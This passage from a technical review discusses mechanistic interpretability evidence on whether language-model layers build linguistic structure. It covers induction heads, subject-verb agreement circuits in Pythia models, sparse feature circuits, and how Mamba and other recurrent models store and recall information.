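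The share of neighbouring groups rose up to about the middle of both networks and then fell. Shuffling the text reduced this share, so the groups depend on normal word order. The gradual rise and fall supports overlap between the layers more than a sequence of separate stages. If each layer joined the groups from the layer below, groups of five tokens should peak later than groups of three, but groups of three, four and five all followed much the same curve. Sakajo and colleagues did not compare the groups with parse trees, so they may not be constituents.

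In successive training checkpoints of OLMo2 7B, small groups did become common earlier than larger ones. But the larger groups appeared in the middle layers too, so the layers did not follow the order of learning.

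## Circuits for subject-verb agreement in transformers

Researchers have intervened on several circuits in transformers to show that a later layer uses what an earlier one computed. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out one behaviour. The best understood circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of attention heads in different layers. Given the random words "lamp river seven lamp", the pair predicts "river" in two steps:

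1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each word to the word after it. The vector at "river" now also contains the information that the previous word was "lamp".
2. At the second "lamp", a head in a later layer, the induction head, attends to the position whose previous word was "lamp". It copies "river" from there and raises the probability of "river" as the next word.

The induction head depends on the earlier head to record, at "river", which word came before. This is why induction heads appear in transformers with two attention layers but not in those with one. A recurrent network could do step 1 by carrying information forward through time, without a separate layer.

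Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running a model on repeated random sequences, where it cannot rely on common phrases. An induction head attends to the word that followed the current word's previous occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict that word. Models usually predict words late in a text better than early ones, and removing the induction heads from small models greatly reduced this advantage. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. For example, induction heads form at the same point in training as the advantage appears.

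*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested larger models on artificial sequences that they had to learn from context. Setting the induction heads to zero reduced predictions to chance level in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and made them much worse in a model with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. In a reduced version of a two-layer transformer, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that changes along only three directions in the space of weights account for the emergence of an induction head.

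Induction heads therefore meet one requirement of the stacking claim, that a later layer computes something from an earlier layer's feature. But the feature only identifies the previous word, and the circuit works equally well on random words, so it does not parse the sentence. After "The cabinet is old. The keys to the cabinet", an induction head would make "is" more likely, because "is" followed "cabinet" earlier. To predict "are", the model needs a circuit that tracks the subject, "keys".

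### From "keys" to "are" in pythia-1b

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced a circuit for subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b, a transformer with about a billion parameters. Its 16 layers are numbered 0 to 15, and the MLP in each layer has 8,192 hidden units, or neurons.

They used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". One member of each pair is the base sentence *b* and the other is the source sentence *s*. The agreement gap *G* compares the probabilities of the two verbs:

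$$G = \text{average of } \log \frac{p(\text{verb that fits } b)}{p(\text{verb that fits } s)}$$

On 192 test pairs, the gap was 3.48 when the model read the base sentence, so the correct verb was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. It was −3.48 when the model read the source sentence. Yao and colleagues then measured how far a set of components *C* controls this gap:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{average}}}{G^{b}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

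To test whether *C* was necessary, they replaced its activations with their averages. A score of 100% means that the preference for the correct verb disappeared. To test whether *C* was sufficient, they kept the base sentence but gave *C* its activations from the source sentence. Here 100% means that the swap had as much effect as changing the subject itself.

The circuit they arrived at has 18 neurons and one attention head. For "The keys to the cabinet", it works as follows:

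| Position | Layers | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 1–12 | 10 neurons | Become active if the noun is plural |
| cabinet | 13 | 1 attention head | Brings the subject's number to the point of prediction |
| cabinet | 14 | 3 neurons | Favour the verb form that agrees with the subject |
| cabinet | 14–15 | 5 neurons | Weaken that preference |

The ten neurons at "keys" have average activations of about −0.1 for singular nouns and between 1.0 and 3.6 for plural ones. The attention head then carries the grammatical number directly to "cabinet", whereas the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied had to store it in a memory cell through each word in between. The signal uses one of the 256 dimensions of the head's output.

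In layer 14, one neuron's activation averages 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones. It raises the probability of "are", "were" and "have" and lowers that of "is", "was" and "has". Two other neurons in that layer respond to singular subjects and have the opposite effect. The last five neurons in the table work against agreement, and ablating them all widened the gap by about 25%.

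When Yao and colleagues replaced the whole circuit's activations with averages, the gap shrank from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. When they swapped in activations from the source sentence, the gap fell to −2.29, which means the model gave the wrong verb about ten times the probability of the right one. The sufficiency was therefore (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48), or 83%. Using the head with every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons as in the circuit, raised necessity only to 83% and sufficiency to 88%. The head alone had a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%.

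Yao and colleagues looked for candidate neurons using relevance patching, a fast way to estimate each neuron's influence, from *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025). It replaces a separate intervention on every component with a single backward pass through a simplified version of the network. Such estimates can be badly wrong. On another language task, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that an older method's scores for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.006 with the results of real interventions, compared with 0.956 for relevance patching. Yao and colleagues therefore tested the selected neurons by intervening on them. They also chose some candidates by hand, and they do not regard the circuit as complete, because a second attention head and neurons at the preposition carry some of the signal.

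They found the circuit with sentences such as "The guard near the doctors" and then tested it on others.

| Sentence opening | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| 80 openings from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |
| The guard near the doctors often | – | 42% |

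The circuit transfers well except when an adverb comes right before the verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons in layers 14 and 15 may be specific to predictions after a noun phrase. That cannot be the full explanation, because the circuit is 80% sufficient after "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb.

### The circuit moves while behaviour stays the same

The Pythia models come with saved copies from many points in training, so Yao and colleagues could repeat the search at each stage. Pythia-1b had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when it chose correctly for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs. At the end of training, it did so in 94.8%. The circuit changed a great deal while performance stayed fairly stable. The first row of the table gives the estimated number of subject neurons needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency, and the other rows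 give the lower of each head's two scores.

| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject neurons needed | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Layer 15, head 7 | 49% | 51% | 43% | 25% | 9% | 4% |
| Layer 15, head 2 | 31% | 24% | 18% | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| Layer 13, head 7 | under 4% | 12% | 22% | 41% | 55% | 67% |

Many of the neurons stayed the same during training, but the head they mainly acted through changed from head 7 in layer 15 early on to head 7 in layer 13 by the end. Yao and colleagues established this by swapping a neuron's activation and then repeating the swap with the connection to one head held fixed. The part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head.

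The same thing happened in most of ten smaller networks, versions of pythia-410m with different random seeds. At step 2,000 they needed between 345 and 766 subject neurons. By the end, nine of them needed between 6 and 58, while the tenth needed 255 after a late setback in training. The leading head changed in six of the ten, moving to an earlier layer in three, to a later one in two, and within the same layer in one.

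This is a problem for any version of the stacking claim that assigns each layer a level of language. The main head for agreement was two layers lower at step 143,000 than at step 2,000, although agreement had not become a simpler grammatical task. In Hermans and Schrauwen's character networks, the division of work between layers similarly depended on how the networks were trained, whereas in pythia-1b it changed within a single training run.

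### How much of the depth builds new structure?

The circuit spans 15 layers, but most of them seem to pass on a distinction that is present almost from the start. The circuit's neuron in layer 1 has an average activation of 1.80 for plural nouns, −0.12 for singular nouns and −0.10 for words that are not nouns. The neuron in layer 12 still detects plural nouns, with averages of 2.87, −0.08 and 0.01. Yao and colleagues call the ten subject neurons amplifiers.

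They suspect that the MLP in layer 0 constructs the number feature. When they replaced its activations at the subject with their average, the probability of the correct verb fell by more than half, while doing the same in layer 5 made almost no difference. This evidence is weak, because ablating layer 0 does broad damage and may erase the noun's identity along with its number. If they are right, the feature is a property of one word, because in Pythia models a layer's attention heads and its MLP work in parallel, so the MLP in layer 0 processes "keys" before any information from other words has reached it.

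The attention head in layer 13 is the best candidate for a step from words to phrases. A noun phrase gets its number from its main noun, so when the head brings "plural" to "cabinet", the model has, in a sense, marked "the keys to the cabinet" as plural. The interventions show that this mark depends on neurons in lower layers and that the model uses it to choose the verb, which comes close to fully supporting the claim.

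But the head moves a value without combining it with anything. In the small example with units D, S and P, P represented a property that neither D nor S had, whereas the number that arrives at "cabinet" was already present at "keys". The structural part of the task is to take the number from "keys" and ignore "cabinet". That depends on the components that steer the head's attention, which the circuit does not include and which need not represent a phrase. In the test sentences, the subject was nearly always the first noun, and the other noun followed a preposition or belonged to a relative clause. The model does not simply use the first noun, since the circuit was still 85% sufficient for openings such as "At the office, the guard near the doctors". But it could use a rule such as "ignore nouns after a preposition", which needs only nearby words.

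By the end of training, the head drew on the preposition about half as strongly as on the subject, so some number information apparently reaches "to" before it reaches "cabinet". A preposition right after a noun signals that the noun phrase continues, and a model could use that signal to keep the subject's number available. Yao and colleagues left these neurons out of the circuit, so their role is still unresolved.

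### Features with names

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for agreement circuits made of features that people can interpret. They studied Pythia-70M, a much smaller model with six layers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of its attention heads, its MLPs and its residual stream. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

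$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction that represents one feature, and $f_i$ is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, which made up 1–15% of the variance. Human raters gave the features in the agreement circuits an average interpretability score of 62 out of 100, compared with 30 for neurons.

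The method also estimates how much an earlier feature *u* affects the choice of verb through a later feature *d*. For neighbouring components, the estimate is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u_{\text{other}} - u_{\text{original}})$$

where *m* is the difference between the log probabilities of the two verbs. Suppose that changing "parent" to "parents" raises *u* by 2, that *d* rises by 0.5 for each unit of *u*, and that *m* rises by 0.3 for each unit of *d*. The strength of the link is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. This comes closer than any layer comparison to the test that the stacking claim needs, because it asks whether a particular lower feature changes a particular higher one. It is still an estimate from slopes. Marks and colleagues compared their estimates for single features with real interventions and found good agreement, but they did not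 report the same comparison for links.

In their circuit for openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", some features at "athlete" detect whether the noun is singular or plural, and others respond to the start of the relative clause. At the last word of the clause, attention brings in the subject's number, and further features promote singular or plural verbs. The route is much the same as in pythia-1b, with added features for the phrase between the subject and the verb.

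Those features are less structural than they sound, because they respond to the relative pronoun or the preposition, which a network can recognise from one word. The circuits for relative clauses and for prepositional phrases share more than 85% of their features. Either the network has a general category for "something that modifies the noun before it", or it reacts to a set of words that often follow a subject. The circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand, which has 86 features and error terms, also leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. With everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value, the model kept only 21% of its preference for the correct verb.

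Marks and colleagues describe how, for simple inputs such as "The parents", early-layer features that detect a noun's number feed into later-layer features that promote a verb form. The later features are more general than the noun detectors because they respond to anything that predicts that verb form. Going from "this noun is plural" to "expect a plural verb" is a change of category in the order that the claim predicts, but it is not a step from smaller constituents to larger ones.

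The clearest combination of two features is in a circuit that continues numbered lists. In text such as "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter", some features detect that a "3" followed the previous "Chapter", as an induction head would. Others turn a number or letter into its successor. A feature in layer 5 uses both to predict "4". Neither input alone is enough for this prediction, so the feature is a good match for unit P, although it does not involve phrases.

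A circuit that predicts "to" is closer to grammatical processing. In "They asked us to", the model first detects a verb that often takes an infinitive, and a later feature responds to the object and promotes "to". Being an object is a relation between words, so this feature might use information about the verb. However, "us" is recognisable as an object from its form alone, and Marks and colleagues did not test whether the feature depends on the preceding verb.

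A larger model also has a circuit this small. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb when the other MLP neurons were set to their average values. Ablating those 200 removed nearly all of that preference. The analysis needed no sparse autoencoder, which removes one source of error.

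They also studied questions that require two steps, from a city to its state and from the state to its capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step, and changing their activity changed the answer. The model therefore computes one result and uses it in later layers to reach another. These questions are about geography, so the finding does not show that the model handles phrases the same way.

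### Other kinds of agreement and other languages

Nearly all of these circuits concern the number of English verbs in sentences built from a few templates, and the most detailed one comes from a single network. Yao and colleagues mention one exception, Ferrando and Costa-jussà's finding that an attention head in Gemma 2B carries number in both English and Spanish. The templates also leave out nested sentences like "The sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoid the farmer", on which the Italian LSTMs failed. Marks and colleagues tested inner verbs, but only directly after their subjects, as in "The athlete that the managers like". The circuit for that case resembled the one for simple sentences.

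Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, cover far more of grammar in less detail. They ran seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on all 67 BLiMP tests. For each test, they selected the 1% of units in the residual stream whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The units selected using one half of a test's sentences overlapped by 63–95% with those selected using the other half. Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on the test by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from less than one point in DeepSeek's model to 21 in Gemma.

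They then compared three kinds of agreement: between subject and verb, between determiner and noun ("these books"), and between a pronoun such as "themselves" and the noun it refers to. Different kinds of agreement shared 15–23% of their selected units, whereas agreement tests shared 6–8% with tests of other grammatical rules. The overlap expected by chance is 1%. No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 tests, which is evidence against a general syntax module.

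Shared units fit the idea that a model computes a feature such as "plural" once and uses it in several constructions, but some of these units may respond to any unexpected word. In a control experiment, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, which is only slightly less than the lowest overlap between kinds of agreement and more than the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar.

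The pattern was similar in Russian and Chinese, which were tested only in Gemma. English agreement units overlapped with Russian ones by 10% and with Chinese ones by 2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

These units may also differ from the ones in the circuits. Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured activity at the end of complete sentences, after any mistake had occurred, so their method can pick out units that react to an error. The neurons in pythia-1b, by contrast, act before the verb appears. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analyses as primarily correlational, and they did not test whether removing the units shared by two kinds of agreement harms both. They also did not trace what those units receive from earlier layers, so the overlap cannot show whether any of them combines simpler features.

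## Mamba and other recent recurrent language models

Recurrent layers have returned to large language models since 2023, mainly because attention requires a lot of computation on long texts. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its work grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent layer only updates a fixed-size state for each token. LSTMs have this advantage too, but they are slow to train because each step needs the hidden state from the previous one. State space models avoid this delay by using a simpler update. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. Its successors are Mamba-2 and Mamba-3.

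### A linear state update

Each Mamba layer processes many numbers per token in parallel. For one of them, $x_t$, the update has this form in Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), *Beyond State Capacity*:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t$$

$$\bar{A}_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \qquad \bar{B}_t = \Delta_t B_t$$

The state $h_t$ is a short list of numbers, 16 in the smallest Mamba model. $A$ contains learned negative values. In earlier state space models, $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ were the same at every step. Mamba computes them from the current token's vector, so the token determines how much the layer keeps, writes and reads out.

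The gate $\Delta_t$ controls both how much old content the state keeps and how much of the new token it adds. If $A = -1$ and $\Delta_t = 0.01$, the state keeps 99% of its old content and adds almost nothing. With $\Delta_t = 3$, it keeps 5% and gives the new token a large weight.

The update contains no tanh, so two steps combine into one of the same form:

$$h_2 = \bar{A}_2 \bar{A}_1 h_0 + (\bar{A}_2 \bar{B}_1 x_1 + \bar{B}_2 x_2)$$

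A computer can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs and keep merging the results in the same way, processing 1,024 steps in about ten rounds. This works only if the gates are known in advance, so they cannot depend on the state.

### What has to come from the layer below

An LSTM's gates receive the layer's own previous hidden state as input. In the agreement network that Lakretz and colleagues studied, unit 1150 seemed to use this connection to protect the subject's stored grammatical number until the main verb. A Mamba layer has no such connection. Its gates can treat "watches" differently from "greets" on the grounds that "watches" is inside a relative clause only if the layer's input contains that information.

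Part of the input comes from a short convolution, which usually mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. In "the keys to the cabinet", the window at "cabinet" extends back to "keys", so the gates could depend on the preposition without information from lower layers. In a longer phrase, a lower layer has to supply that information.

One Mamba layer can still combine a stored feature with the current word, because $C_t$ is computed from the current word and multiplies the state. In the small example with units D, S and P, the state could store D while the current word supplied S, and their product would mark "the keys" as a plural noun phrase without delay. But the layer can only sum its stored features, with weights that depend on the current input. The network needs another layer to multiply two stored features or apply a threshold to their sum.

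Mamba is therefore between an LSTM and a transformer. It can carry information through time within a layer, but it has to do more of its nonlinear processing across layers. That makes the stacking claim more plausible for Mamba than for an LSTM, although the equations don't require the features passed upwards to be phrases.

### Models that use recurrent layers

Some moderate-sized models use Mamba layers without attention. Yarden and colleagues ran two of them. NVIDIA's Mamba-2 model has 8 billion parameters and 56 layers, and Mistral's Codestral Mamba has 7.3 billion parameters and 64 layers.

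Other models combine recurrent and attention layers. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, tested a 30-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, which combines Mamba-2 layers with attention and activates about 3 billion parameters per token. Earlier hybrids include Jamba, Zamba and Hymba. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* that hybrids typically have equal numbers of recurrent and attention layers, though some use more recurrent layers for efficiency. Most hybrids alternate the two, while Hymba runs them side by side on the same input.

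Attention gives a hybrid model a second way to use information from distant words, so findings about how pure Mamba models divide work between layers may not hold for hybrids.

### How Mamba recalls a pair

Recall is the mechanism that researchers understand best. After "A 6 B 3 C 7", a model that reads "B" again should predict "3". *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) explains how a single simplified Mamba layer can do this.

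1. The convolution joins each token to the one before it, which gives the pairs (A, 6), (6, B), (B, 3) and so on.
2. The state stores each pair, with the first token as the key and the second as the value.
3. When a token arrives, the layer compares it with all the stored keys and reads out the value of the one that matches.

If $x_t$ is the vector of the current token, the output is

$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau \, (x_{\tau-1} \cdot x_t)$$

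If each token has its own dimension, the product in parentheses is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. At the second "B", only the pair (B, 3) has a matching key, so the sum is the vector for "3". Real models have far fewer dimensions than tokens, so the keys overlap slightly and errors grow with the number of pairs.

Koren and colleagues found nearly this structure in the weights of a trained linear version. A simplified layer with a convolution over two tokens had almost perfect recall, but it failed completely without the convolution. So the state depends on pairs that an earlier component has formed.

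However, both components belong to the same layer, whereas a transformer needs two attention layers to do the same job, as the work on induction heads showed. The number of layers is therefore a poor measure of how many steps a computation takes, and a feature found in layer 10 of Mamba need not be as elaborate as one in layer 10 of a transformer.

Koren and colleagues trained simplified networks of different depths and found that extra layers helped recall in the same way as a larger state. Accuracy depended on the number of layers multiplied by the size of each layer's state, so two layers with a state of 16 did about as well as one with a state of 32. This agrees with Lizaire and colleagues' finding that depth can improve memory without making anything more abstract.

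### Recall from a tree

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, tested whether the same mechanism handles hierarchical data. They trained small networks on strings from an artificial grammar, in which each rule produces a group of symbols whose last symbol is the parent of the others. Each network then had to answer a question about one parent and child. Because the distance between the two varies, a rule such as "take the next symbol" does not work.

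To locate the mechanism, they replaced the first symbol of the pair (the key) with a wrong one, which usually made the answer wrong. They then restored the original activations at one position in the input to the second layer. If restoring them at the other symbol (the value) corrects the answer, the first layer has already stored the link between the two symbols there, and the second layer uses it. If restoring them at the question corrects the answer, the first layer has done the whole lookup.

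Transformers stored the link at the value, whereas ordinary Mamba networks completed the retrieval within a single layer without storing it there. When Arora and colleagues removed the convolution, Mamba used the two-layer method instead. The largest network without the convolution still gave the correct answer an average probability of 93.4%.

This is the closest any intervention on Mamba comes to the stacking claim, because the first layer records a relation within a tree and a second layer uses it. It is still far from building phrases, because the relation links two symbols, much as a dependency links two words, and the network does not have to combine small groups into larger ones. Mamba also used two layers only after the researchers removed a standard part of the model.

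### Gates that depend on lower layers

Yarden and colleagues found a clearer dependence between layers in the two large Mamba-2 models. They gave each model a name, then a long phonebook, and asked for that person's number. A model given the name in advance needs to store only one number, so a small state should be enough. But both models did badly on long phonebooks. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy.

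The gates caused the difference. When the researchers copied the gate values for the number's ten digits from the marked version into the unmarked one, accuracy rose almost to that of the marked version. The reverse swap lowered accuracy to that of the unmarked version. Multiplying the gates at those digits by a constant could make recall nearly perfect or nearly impossible.

Probes showed why the gates were wrong. In the marked version, a probe on the token vectors could detect within one or two layers whether a digit belonged to the right entry. In the unmarked version, the probe's accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten layers, and the gates reflected the distinction several layers after that. Copying gates layer by layer helped most in the early and middle layers, some of which store information before their gates reflect which entry matters.

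The lower layers thus build a feature that marks the entry to remember, and the gates in higher layers depend on it to store the right content. This feature concerns relevance to a question, not grammar, but the same method would suit studying subject-verb agreement. A researcher could take the gate values at "cabinet" from a sentence where it is the subject, copy them into "The keys to the cabinet" one layer at a time, and see at which layer this makes the model lose the plural number of "keys".

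### Names in a pretrained model

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a task with ordinary sentences. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office, and the model should complete "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to" with "Lucas". Mamba-370m, which has 48 layers numbered from 0, completes about 96% of such sentences correctly.

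They looked for the smallest sets of layers that had to move sentence-specific information between words. Layers 15 and 39 were in every set, and layer 39 always helped most. Its convolution moves each name one position forward, and its state then stores the name. The researchers could make the model predict a different name by changing the representations that enter this state. They think earlier layers add information to the names before layer 39 uses them, but they did not establish what that information is.

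To solve the indirect object identification task, a model only has to find the name that appears once. It can do this by remembering which names were repeated, without identifying an indirect object.

### Influence and damage by depth

If layers built on one another steadily, one might expect a gradual change with depth. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, report such a change in three Mamba models. Their influence score for a token at position *k* adds up its possible effects on a layer's output at that position and all later ones:

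$$\text{influence}(k) = \sum_{j \ge k} \Big\lVert \bar{C}_j \Big(\prod_i \bar{A}_i\Big) \bar{B}_k \Big\rVert$$

The product runs over the steps between the two positions. The table gives the average score in each third of the layers.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130m | 19 | 75 | 217 |
| Mamba-2.8b | 43 | 190 | 283 |
| Mamba-2.8b, trained on SlimPajama | 73 | 250 | 457 |

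Mabrok and Zafari interpret the rise as a sign that Mamba integrates information gradually. The score does not establish this, because it measures effects on the layer's own output, not on the model's prediction. A layer whose weights produce large numbers gets a high score even if later layers don't use its output. The paper is also inconsistent about recency, since the abstract describes a strong bias towards recent tokens but earlier tokens have more influence in the experiments.

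Removing layers gives different results from the influence scores. Lee and colleagues trained hybrids from scratch and removed one block at a time. Removing the first block did the most damage, lowering recall by up to 90%. In Mamba-370m, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that layers 0 and 39 mattered most to the names task, and that they could remove about half of the layers with little loss. These results do not contradict the influence scores, since every stack depends on its first layer, but neither kind of measurement involves grammar.

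### Reading the state and the residual stream separately

In Mamba, a concept can be present at a given layer in the residual stream or in the layer's recurrent state. Wang and Reid compared the two in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3. They calculated how a small change to each would, on average, affect the final layer's output at the current and later tokens. They used these average effects to translate the activations into words, without training a probe on labels.

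One prompt was "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". The text never mentions Seattle, but in one of Mamba-2's middle layers, "Seattle" ranked first in the recurrent state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer during "its northern border" and returned at the end.

The next table shows how well the method recovered such unstated concepts from Mamba-2 on four kinds of task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

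| Task | Residual stream | State | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with two steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Order of arithmetic operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Correcting a typo | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |

A probe on the residual stream alone can therefore miss much of what a recurrent model contains. On two-step, multilingual and arithmetic tasks, concepts were also clearest at an earlier layer in the recurrent state than in the residual stream. Comparing Mamba's layers as Blevins and colleagues compared those of LSTMs could therefore give a different order depending on whether the probe is on the state or the residual stream.

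Wang and Reid then edited both places across the middle half of the network. With their best method, Mamba-2 ranked the new concept among its five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials. Changing the answer to a two-step question was much harder. When they replaced the intermediate concept with another, Mamba-2 gave the answer that followed from the new concept in only 7 of 90 trials. The model had answered only 25 of the 90 original questions correctly, so its limited knowledge may explain part of the failure. In Mamba-3, their best method produced the intended answer in 16 of 90 trials when they edited the state alone and in none when they also edited the residual stream.

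These experiments are about general concepts such as cities and countries. They show that concepts persist in the state and can affect the model's output, but they are weak evidence that later layers reliably compute new results from those concepts.

### Do Mamba and Pythia learn the same features?

Nagaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m, the transformer in which Marks and colleagues had traced agreement circuits. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and took features from one layer near the middle of each, 12,288 from Mamba and 32,768 from Pythia. For every Mamba feature *m*, they looked for the Pythia feature *p* with the greatest overlap:

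$$J(m, p) = \frac{\text{tokens where both are active}}{\text{tokens where at least one is active}}$$

They counted a Mamba feature as aligned if its best overlap was above 0.35, and 12,285 features (99.98%) met that threshold. They concluded that the two models represent language in nearly the same way.

The numbers do not support such a strong conclusion. The highest overlap was 0.41, so even the best-matched features were active together on fewer than half of the tokens where either was active. The researchers also chose the threshold after seeing the scores and had no baseline from random pairs. Two unrelated features that were each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33 by chance. Features from a sparse autoencoder should be active much less often, but without a baseline it is unclear how far above chance the scores are.

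Nagaraj and colleagues also suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to mix unrelated patterns in one feature. Their evidence is a single pair of features, one from Pythia and one from Mamba. The Pythia feature responded to line breaks after times such as "5:00" in tables, while its Mamba counterpart also responded to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and some capitals in Spanish text. Mamba's autoencoder had far fewer features, which could also explain the mixture. The researchers acknowledge this and present the limited-state explanation as a hypothesis.

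The study describes these patterns as syntax, but they are formatting. It covers only one layer of each model, so it cannot show whether features become more complex from layer to layer.

### Syntax in recurrent models is almost untested

No one seems to have traced an agreement circuit in Mamba, as Yao and colleagues did in pythia-1b, or run a layer-by-layer test of parse-tree labels like the one on LSTMs. The same appears to be true of RWKV and xLSTM, two other recent recurrent designs. The review by Graichen and colleagues covers only transformers. The original claim has therefore hardly been tested on the recurrent language models now in use.

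A few results concern grammar. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) reports that Mamba-130m forgets some parts of speech more often than others, judging by which words are missing from reconstructions of its state. *Lost in State Space* (2026) trained probes on the same model to judge whether sentences are grammatical. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe on the average of the model's outputs scored 0.25, and one on the final state scored exactly 0. The final state did hold some information about the sentences, because a probe on it classified their sentiment with 79% accuracy. Neither grammaticality probe was used to compare layers or look for phrases.

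The only sign that hierarchical structure builds up gradually comes from nested brackets. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes could read the structure of bracket strings from a transformer almost as soon as training began, whereas in Mamba it became readable layer by layer. This is what we would expect if Mamba needs several layers to do what an LSTM can do over several time steps. However, this evidence comes only from probes, and brackets are much simpler than sentences.
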